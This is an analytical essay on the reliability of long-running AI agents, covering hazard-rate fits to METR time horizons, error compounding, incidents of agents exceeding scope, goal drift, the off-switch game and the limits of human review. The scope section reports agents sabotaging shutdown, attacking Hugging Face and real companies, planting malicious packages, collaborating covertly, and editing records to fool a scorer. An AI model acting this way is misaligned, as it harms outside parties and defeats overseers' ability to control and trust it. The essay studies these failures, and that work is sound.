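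A hazard that falls as the task goes on fits better. Hamilton (2026) had already made this suggestion, using a puzzle from biology called Peto's paradox. A blue whale has a thousand times as many cells as a person and lives longer, but it doesn't get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because large animals have evolved better ways of correcting errors. Hamilton wanted to know whether AI agents also became more robust the longer they kept going, so he fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one number to Ord's formula:

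S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If the shape k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. The hazard falls with time if k is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton found a shape below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. The figures for Mythos Preview imply a shape of at most about 0.7, and less if its true 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours. Hamilton's analysis convinced Ord, who accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents probably don't have a half-life after all.

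The table compares the two formulas with a log-logistic curve, the kind METR uses. Each row assumes a 50% horizon of exactly 16 hours, and the last two rows also match the 80% figure for Mythos Preview.

| Curve | Task length for 99% success | Task length for 80% success | Chance of success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 14 minutes | 5.2 hours | 18% |
| Weibull, shape 0.69 | 2 minutes | 3.1 hours | 27% |
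| Log-logistic | 4 minutes | 3.1 hours | 32% |

A falling hazard implies a higher success rate on very long tasks, and a lower one on short tasks, than a constant hazard does. Under every curve, the 40-hour task is still far from safe to leave unsupervised, and the 99% horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds 99% of the time, is 15 minutes or less. Hamilton couldn't determine which two-parameter curve was right. The Weibull fitted better for seven language models and METR's curve for another seven, and the two differ mainly at the extremes, where there is little data. Ord reports that across Hamilton's fits the Weibull gives a 99% horizon only one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and he calls these high-reliability horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

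METR's data don't show that an operator can relax once an agent has survived the first few hours, because METR compares different tasks and doesn't track the risk within a single run. The curve can flatten just because some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard, with a half-life of two hours, and half are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours. The agent then completes 74% of two-hour tasks, 61% of four-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 45% of 16-hour tasks. If one constant hazard applied to all tasks, a 74% success rate at two hours would fall to 9% at 16. The agent seems to get safer as it goes on because it fails nearly all the hard 16-hour tasks but still completes most of the easy ones, even though its hazard stays constant within each task.

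Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that if the 80% horizon on a curve like METR's is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the curve is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is less than a fifth of its 50% horizon, so its curve is compatible with all three.

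Zhao could partly get around the problem because METR runs each task several times. If the hazard is constant, an agent should succeed in both of two separate runs of a one-hour task about as often as in one run of a two-hour task, because the total risk is the same. The two short runs should go worse if the hazard is highest at the start, and better if it rises over time. Zhao found no evidence in any of the main analyses that the hazard falls. For the five most capable models in METR's older data, two short runs went better than one long one, which suggests that the hazard rises. Zhao also cites a result by Merlet Echavarría, who measured the task length at which agents have a 50% chance of succeeding in all of four runs. With a constant hazard, this would be a quarter of the ordinary horizon, but it was about 43%.

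These results don't prove that agents get worse as they go on. In METR's newer data, the rising hazard no longer appeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually been timed on. The method also assumes that long tasks are no harder per hour than short ones. If they are harder, the results would look the same even if agents didn't get worse over time. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to stop the same task at several points and see how many runs had already gone wrong. Until they do, a supervisor has no good reason to pay less attention on the second day of a task than on the first.

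### How far to trust the horizons

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks, because the best models can solve most of it. Estimates below 16 hours can also be imprecise. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR has few very long tasks and has often had to guess how long people would need for them. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that her colleague David Rein calls the measurement "extremely noisy".

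Time horizons depend heavily on the human completion times used to calculate them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in these times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 16-hour horizon could then really be 7 hours or 37. With a constant hazard, the chance of completing the 40-hour task would be 2% with a 7-hour horizon and 47% with a 37-hour one. The rate of improvement is more certain, since the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

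The time a task takes a person is an uneven measure of how hard it is for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for an AI hardly increases between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Extending an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

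METR's tasks are also tidier than most work because they are self-contained, have clear criteria for success, and can be scored automatically. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of the ways they differ from real tasks, including that very few of them punish mistakes. That is a large omission for anyone deciding whether to leave an agent alone, because a test in which mistakes have few consequences can't show how much damage the failed runs would do. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the 50% success threshold used in the chart that alarmed people about Mythos Preview, and points out that nobody had figures for it at 95% or 99%.

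To try to keep up with the models, METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. The new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that call for judgement than on coding.

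Estimates based on AI companies' own data are far lower than METR's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for requests that were unclear or impossible. Extrapolating from METR's chart would have the newest models reach 80% success on tasks of nearly nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure.

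Part of this gap comes from measuring different people's time. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and by Naam's account someone who already knows the field might be up to ten times faster. Sixteen minutes of an insider's time could then equal 2 hours 40 minutes of a newcomer's, which is close to METR's figure for Mythos Preview but still far short of nine hours. A company considering running an agent unsupervised should probably give more weight to its own records than to either chart.

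### Errors that breed errors

Risk might rise during a run partly because an agent reads its own earlier work. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave language models a table that listed many words and a number for each. At every turn, a model had to look up some words and add their numbers to a running total. The steps never got harder, but the models made mistakes more often as the turns went by.

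The need to keep track of a longer text only partly explains why models make more errors as a task goes on. When researchers varied the number of errors in the record of a model's earlier turns, the model was more likely to go wrong if the record contained more of them, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models showed it too. Models that reason in writing before they answer were much less affected, and could also carry out far longer sequences in a single turn, more than 1,000 steps in GPT-5's case.

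Self-conditioning undermines the simple calculation at the start of this section, because an error at the fortieth step may lower the chance of success at the hundredth below 99%. But Sinha and colleagues mainly wanted to show that small improvements in accuracy matter more than they seem to. If steps are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. Raising its accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, to 99.9%, extends that to 693 steps.

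An average success rate also doesn't show how an agent fails. If an agent fails at a fifth of its tasks, and always the same ones, its owner can learn to give those to someone else, but if the failures are random, the owner has to check everything. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by a group that includes the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, uses four measures of reliability from fields such as aviation. An agent should behave the same way when someone repeats a task, cope when conditions change, recognise when it is likely to fail, and do limited harm when it does. The group tested 14 models on two sets of tasks and found that reliability had improved only slightly while the models' abilities had improved a lot.

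Of the four, recognising likely failure matters most for an agent without a supervisor. An agent that can do this, as Duplex often could, needs a person available to help, but nobody has to watch it. An agent that can't will carry on confidently, so someone else has to notice that it is failing.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used agents for programming and other tasks. Agents' success rates rose at most levels of difficulty between January and July. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI says agents still need a lot of steering, especially on complex tasks.

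This is some of the best evidence that long-running agents need operators in practice, but an intervention doesn't always mean that the agent would have failed without it. A researcher may have changed her mind about what she wanted, or stepped in to save 20 minutes on a task that the agent would have finished anyway. OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the sessions and left out those with unclear outcomes. The figure also means that nearly half of the successful tasks needed no intervention, though it doesn't show how many unattended tasks failed. To find out how much the interventions contributed, OpenAI would have to give agents a random sample of the same tasks and forbid anyone to help.

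### Agents that check their own work

All of these calculations treat every error as fatal, but people often catch and correct their errors, and increasingly agents do too. A programmer who writes a faulty line usually finds out a minute later, when the program won't run, and fixes it.

The Bun port shows how much difference frequent checks make. Sumner estimated that it would take three engineers a year, or roughly 5,000 hours of work. With a constant hazard rate and a 16-hour half-life, the chance of completing a 5,000-hour task is less than one in 10^90. The port nevertheless worked, with 19 known regressions. METR wouldn't count it as one 5,000-hour task, because much of it consisted of separate files that agents could translate in parallel, and Sumner stepped in several times. But the agents also made many thousands of errors that the compiler, the tests or the reviewing agents caught,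 so in effect machines were checking their work every few minutes.

If automatic checks catch 90% of the errors that would otherwise be fatal, the half-life becomes ten times longer. It rises from 16 hours to 160, and the agent completes the 40-hour task 84% of the time without anyone watching. An agent can't get this improvement just by rechecking its work, because the agents in METR's tests could already run and correct their code, so the 16-hour horizon already includes any benefit from that. The additional checks have to catch errors the agent would have missed, which could take a better test suite or a reviewer that tends to miss different errors. Bun's reviewing agents never saw the reasoning behind a change, which may have protected them from the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found. But they were copies of the same model, and they also missed the regressions.

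A check also misses errors that its definition of success doesn't cover, which is why the compiler accepted Claude's empty stand-ins. Much long-horizon work has no comparable automatic check. No test can show, a few days later, whether a research question was worth asking. In its November tests, METR asked models to do a task of this kind, designing new ways of evaluating AI. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, a judgment that required people who do this work themselves.

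## Agents that go beyond their instructions

An agent left alone for days may get the job wrong, or get it done in a way that nobody authorised. Suppose an agent can't open a file it needs, so it finds a colleague's password and uses that to finish the work. A manager who looks only at the result will be pleased, but the agent has gone outside its scope, meaning the actions, systems and resources that someone authorised it to use.

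### Skill and scope

Agents fail less as they become more skilled. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to see whether agents could take it over. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Both were given only the objective. GPT-6 Astra took a median of about 43 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra about 15. AISI had authorised the attack, and no security staff were defending the network.

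Models have made no such clear progress in staying within their scope. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* measures how often models cheat in its hacking tests, which it defines as taking an out-of-scope or forbidden action to reach a goal in a way the task shouldn't allow, whether or not the model means to deceive anyone. Every model tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and thinks the way developers train a model matters a great deal.

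A more skilful agent gets stuck less often, so it has fewer reasons to look for a way round the rules, but when it does look, more of what it tries will work. Successful breaches can therefore become more common as skill increases. As an invented example, suppose an agent gets stuck on 20% of its tasks, tries something unauthorised in a tenth of those cases, and succeeds in 5% of its attempts. It commits one successful breach per 1,000 tasks. A more skilful agent might get stuck on only 5% of its tasks and be just as ready to try something unauthorised, but succeed 60% of the time. It would commit three breaches per 1,000 tasks. Greater skill also can't prevent an agent from ever getting stuck, because some tasks have no permitted solution.

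### Why overstepping can be useful

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers prevented it. A chess-playing robot, for example, can't win games while it is switched off, and it could win more games with more computers. So without special precautions, he thought, it would resist being switched off and try to break into other machines. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more generally that some intermediate steps help with so many different final goals that many intelligent systems would probably take them, even if their final goals were harmless.

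An agent has a reason to avoid being stopped if stopping it would make it less likely to achieve its goal. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of finishing a report if nobody interferes, and a 20% chance that its supervisor will stop it first. Its overall chance of finishing is 72%, and disabling the stop button would raise this to 90%. If the agent picks whatever makes finishing most likely, and nothing in its goal counts against disabling the button, it will disable it. An agent that is unsure what its supervisor wants might have a reason to leave the button alone.

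Longer tasks give an agent more chances to overstep its instructions. If an agent meets one obstacle an hour that it could get past by breaking a rule, and it breaks the rule once in 200 times, the chance of at least one violation is about 4% in an eight-hour task, 18% in a 40-hour task and 92% in a 500-hour task. Errors accumulate in the same way, but they often spoil the result, which gives someone a reason to investigate, whereas a violation may improve the result.

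A well-known story about a military drone illustrates the argument but provides no evidence for it. The story was a thought experiment, and no such test ever took place, even in simulation. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites but needed an operator's permission to fire. In his account, the drone killed the operator for refusing permission. When its trainers deducted points for that, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it. News outlets around the world reported this as a simulated test. The Air Force denied running one, and Hamilton said he had misspoken, though he still considered the outcome plausible. Whoever invented the story assumed that the drone would identify attacking the operator as an option and that nothing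 in its training would discourage this.

The theory makes similar assumptions, because Omohundro and Bostrom were reasoning about a system that compares available plans and chooses the one that best serves a fixed goal. Language models don't obviously work like this. Developers train them on human writing and then reward them for answers and actions that people approve of or that pass automatic tests. A model might learn to ask before using someone else's account without having a fixed goal that this habit serves. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain class of mathematical models, most goals make it optimal to keep options open, which usually means staying switched on. But their proof is about optimal behaviour, and a trained model may be far from optimal. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow doubts some of the theory even for ideally rational agents. In *Instrumental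 Divergence* (2024), he imagined agents with randomly chosen desires and found that they would lean towards preserving those desires and keeping their options open, but not towards acquiring resources in general.

These objections don't rule out a weaker version of the theory. If breaking a rule sometimes gets a task finished during training, and the scoring doesn't detect the violation, training will reward rule-breaking even in a system that never compares plans. The theory can't predict how often this happens, so researchers have to measure it.

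In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 of 100 when instructed to allow it. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that one of their own models stopped resisting once it was told plainly that the shutdown took priority over the problems. Much of the resistance therefore seems to have come from unclear instructions, but failing in 7 of 100 runs is still a high rate for a shutdown mechanism.

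### Hugging Face

The most serious evidence comes from tests that went wrong in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must attack a program through one specified weakness. The agents were authorised to use only that weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI had switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking, but most of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model.

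OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

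METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be attacked through the specified weakness. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to fool the scorer. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but thought the scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them for using a forbidden method. They attacked another company to get around this check, but OpenAI had not set up any such check.

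The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope. Even so, more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours quickly joined in. The *Brief independent investigation* also describes one agent that refused because it considered the activity malicious.

These findings have limits. METR's investigators had six days to go through over a thousand very long records, so they delegated much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The 1,200 agents were at most a few per cent of those OpenAI launched, and were usually the ones with impossible tasks. Few office agents are told to hack anything, and few work alongside hundreds of other agents with the same problem. But people often give office agents impossible tasks, usually without realising it.

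### AISI's 122 runs

AISI had an incident of its own later that month. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and authorised them to attack a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. It left them connected to the internet so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. OpenAI notes that the instructions listed several systems as out of scope but didn't specify what the agents were allowed to do on the open internet.

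AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. The project's human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

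Bad configuration explains part of this, since in some runs the instructions misled the agent into concluding that the task had no permitted solution. In other runs the agent had everything it needed and still overstepped. AISI stresses that members of the public can't use these models with this combination of settings, and that it has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. The runs are not fully independent, because later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left behind.

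### Anthropic's breaches

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, and it has since found a fourth incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models were supposed to attack fictional targets. Their instructions didn't list the systems in scope. The instructions also said that the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the test environment had given them access. Anthropic had left off the cyber safeguards that it includes in its released models. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

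Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because the fictional target had the same name. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while publishing a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to think that everything was simulated. It changed its mind after rerunning parts of the records with altered evidence. When researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged that it might do harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames recklessness and biased reasoning that favoured whatever conclusion let the model continue.

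Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. It also says the classifiers in a released model would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. Anthropic is assessing its own products, though it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

### A simulated attack

AISI later tested whether GPT-6 Astra would carry out a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people use. The test ran in a simulation that touched no live systems, again with the cyber classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. After AISI rewrote the instructions to authorise only a list of local systems,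 Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automatic reply with the instruction to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. AISI's main reservation is that a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a simulation, so the percentages might be too high or too low for real systems.

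OpenAI's own results suggest the opposite. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in one test, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that Astra is also significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get round controls in realistic workplace settings. Both sets of results could be right, because the tests were different. If so, a model that behaves better than another on one test can behave much worse on a different test, and a company can't assume that either result will hold in its own systems.

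These incidents support some of Omohundro's predictions better than others. Agents did seek access and resources. The agents that attacked Hugging Face collected credentials, and Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for a phone number it needed. There is less evidence that agents tried to stay switched on. Many agents on the message board ruined or risked their own runs to gather information for the others. In Anthropic's fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to end the task, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* (2026). It had no way to quit, so it looked for other solutions and broke into a stranger's machine.

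Some agents tried to escape scrutiny. At least a fifth of the agents whose records METR studied showed an interest in tampering with those records. In the cases METR saw, the aim was always to fool the scorer, not a person. In AISI's incident, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless after someone publicly challenged the malicious code.

### Goal drift

In these cases the agents kept to their goals but ignored the limits. Over a long run, an agent may also move away from the goal itself, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues measured this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025). They had language models trade in a simulated stock market, gave each one a goal in its standing instructions, and exposed it to pressure towards a competing goal. For example, an agent told to favour low-emission companies might repeatedly encounter reasons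 to pursue profit instead.

Every model drifted from its goal to some extent. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with additional support, kept to it almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (roughly 75,000 words) in the hardest setting. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns from earlier in the text, which resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in simple sums.

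*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, and most of them kept to their goals even under pressure. But when a model took over a run from a weaker one that had already drifted, it often continued to drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted this consistently. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave three coding models an explicit rule to follow over a series of programming tasks. They broke the rule more often when it conflicted with something models tend to favour, such as privacy or security. Pressure from the environment and a longer record of past work also made violations more likely.

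The runs in the original experiment were short by current standards. GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in a median run on Zero Energy, over 700 times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 100,000, though the larger figure may count some text more than once. The finding about inherited drift may matter more for agents that work for days, because they often work in groups or take over from each other. Most of the agents that joined the Hugging Face attack took up a plan that other agents had already begun. The agents that joined were not drifting in the strict sense, since they were still working toward a passing score.

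### Bad tests or untrustworthy agents

One reading of the 2026 incidents is that people misconfigured their tests of powerful tools. They gave agents hacking jobs, switched off the filters, left connections open and sometimes set tasks with no permitted solution. If so, the breaches should stop once testers fix these mistakes and state the scope clearly, and ordinary users should rarely see anything similar.

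The other reading is that nobody can yet trust agents to stay within the scope they are given. If so, some agents will overstep even when the scope is clear and the task is possible, and different models will behave differently under the same conditions. Milder overstepping should also turn up in everyday work. One of METR's three investigators leans toward this reading in Planned Obsolescence, calling the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

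Each reading is partly right. All the breaches happened in hacking tests, and Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Serious breaches were also rare. Of the roughly 141,000 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude might have reached the internet, six were involved in its first three incidents, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company running a million tasks would have about 43 breaches, but most office work is presumably much less likely to lead to a breach than a hacking test.

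However, Mythos 5 took nearly all the unsanctioned actions in AISI's runs. When Anthropic recreated parts of its own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in one test, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Claude's empty stand-ins in the Bun port look like a mild, everyday version of this behavior, since they met the literal request to make the code compile. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames both the company's security and its models. This seems right, because configuration mistakes explain how the agents could reach real victims but not why some models attacked them far more readily than others.

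Neither reading depends on the agents having an inner life, since both make predictions only about what agents do. Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. It learned more by changing the evidence it gave the model and watching whether the model's actions changed, a method that would work equally well on a system with no inner life.

Researchers would have to give agents long, everyday tasks with a written scope and the usual safeguards on to find out which reading fits ordinary work. They would make some of the tasks impossible by permitted means, and count how often the agents stopped and reported this instead of going outside the scope. A misconfigured test couldn't explain a violation under those conditions. Astra's occasional attacks after AISI rewrote its instructions are some of the closest evidence so far, but they came from a hacking simulation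 with the filters off.

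## What a human supervisor adds, and when supervision fails

A person who can block an agent's actions is an obvious safeguard against an agent that makes mistakes or oversteps its instructions. How much this person adds depends mainly on how well they can tell good actions from bad ones. People who supervise machines are often worse at this than the machines' designers expected.

### The off-switch game

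In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine would have a reason to keep its own off switch working. In their game, a robot considering an action can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do whatever is best for the person but doesn't know for certain what that is.

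Call the action's value to the person U, which can be positive or negative, and count switching off as zero. A robot that decides alone should act if the action is good on average and otherwise switch itself off, which is worth max(E[U], 0), where E means the expected value. If the robot waits for a person who judges perfectly, every good action goes ahead and no bad one does, which is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Waiting is never worth less than deciding alone:

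E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Leaving a robot's off switch working is worth strictly more than disabling it whenever the robot's action might turn out either good or bad. Even a robot that is fairly confident in its action has a reason to leave the switch alone, because the person will press it only when pressing it helps.

A robot that is certain what the action is worth has no such reason. It has nothing to learn from the person, and if it thinks the person might make a mistake, it does better to disable the switch. The person may also judge too badly to be worth consulting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch. For a robot whose uncertainty follows a normal distribution, they show that

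gain from waiting = σ²s − |μ|q.

Here σ measures how unsure the robot is about the action's value, and μ is its best estimate of that value. The term s measures how sharply the person's willingness to approve rises as the action gets better, and q is the chance that they overrule the robot's best guess. If the person decides at random, s is zero, and waiting can only do harm. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the assumptions behind this formula as typically unrealistic, and solves the game for any pattern of beliefs and human errors.

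Developers don't build language models to make this calculation, so the game can't predict whether a particular agent will let someone stop it. The game also assumes that the robot can learn the action's value only from the person's decision. If it had another way to learn the value, it might disable the switch, do so, and then decide for itself. Designers also can't simply make robots very unsure of everything, because a robot with too little confidence in its estimates is less useful. But the inequality still shows what a working veto is worth to the person, whatever the agent's motives.

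### A reviewer who makes mistakes

Suppose an agent proposes an action that has a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of being worth −50. Without supervision, the action is worth 4 on average (9 − 5). A perfect reviewer would allow it only when it was good, raising the average to 9.

Real reviewers sometimes block good actions and approve bad ones. If they block a share f of good actions and approve a share m of bad ones, the result is worth 9 − 9f − 5m. If both error rates equal e, the result is worth 9 − 14e, which is better than 4 only if e is below 5/14, or about 0.36. If each review costs 1, the limit falls to about 0.29.

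A reviewer who decides by coin toss reduces the value to 2, while one who approves everything adds nothing, because the value stays at 4. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks, the automatic reply telling GPT-6 Astra to use its best judgement was equivalent to approving everything.

As an agent becomes more reliable, its reviewer must be much more accurate for review to help. If 1% of proposed actions are bad, a proposed action is worth 9.4 on average without review and 9.9 − 10.4e with it, where e is the reviewer's error rate, so review helps only if the reviewer errs less than about 5% of the time. But people tend to get worse at spotting bad actions as these become rarer.

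### Watching a machine that rarely fails

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which was mostly about industrial control rooms. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the machine, which people do especially badly. Even a keen observer struggles to pay attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. The operator is also expected to take over when the automation fails, likely in an unusual and difficult situation, but by then their skills have faded from lack of practice. Better automation can therefore leave the operator with a harder job and less preparation for it.

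Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, can affect even an attentive supervisor. People may follow a machine's wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. A supervisor who has seen an agent get 200 commands right has good reason to expect the next one to be right, and checking it carefully will usually be a waste of time. But the same expectation makes them likely to miss a command that is wrong.

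Rafaela Vasquez was the safety driver supervising the automated Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board criticised Uber for doing too little about "automation complacency" among its drivers. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. A second person might have seen Herzberg in time, but might also have assumed that Vasquez was watching.

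### When people and AI decide together

Accidents show how supervision can fail but not how often it helps. The largest body of evidence on that comes from experiments that compared the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, searched for such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The 74 papers they selected, out of 5,126, reported 106 experiments and 370 separate results. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores, so that they could compare tasks scored in different ways. A g of 0.2 is considered small and 0.5 medium.

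| Performance of people and AI together | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Compared with whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people did better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI did better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. When the AI was better than the person, adding the person made the results worse. In over 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much like someone who approves an agent's actions.

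One group of researchers ran the same experiment with different tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people were right 55% of the time, and people who saw the AI's answer were right 69% of the time. When the task was identifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. If so, human review will help less as agents become more skilled than their reviewers.

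However, a supervisor can lower accuracy and still be worth having. In the example with +10 and −50, the unsupervised agent makes the right choice 90% of the time. A reviewer with an error rate of 20% lowers this to 80%, but raises the average value from 4 to 6.2, because the mistakes the reviewer prevents are much worse than the ones they add. Most of the experiments measured something like accuracy, so they can't show whether people prevented the worst mistakes. They also mostly used short tasks with a fixed set of answers, not projects that an agent carries out over several days. The results varied widely between experiments, and in tasks where people had to create something, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, though the difference could be due to chance.

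Most of these experiments also gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the same 74 papers, found tentative evidence that results were better when participants learned how their decisions had turned out. Explanations from the AI seemed to help people who got this feedback and hurt those who didn't. Someone who approves an agent's commands usually gets misleading feedback, since a harmful command may cause no visible trouble for weeks.

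### How people supervise coding agents

Companies that sell agents can observe how customers supervise them, though they also have a commercial interest in what they report. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

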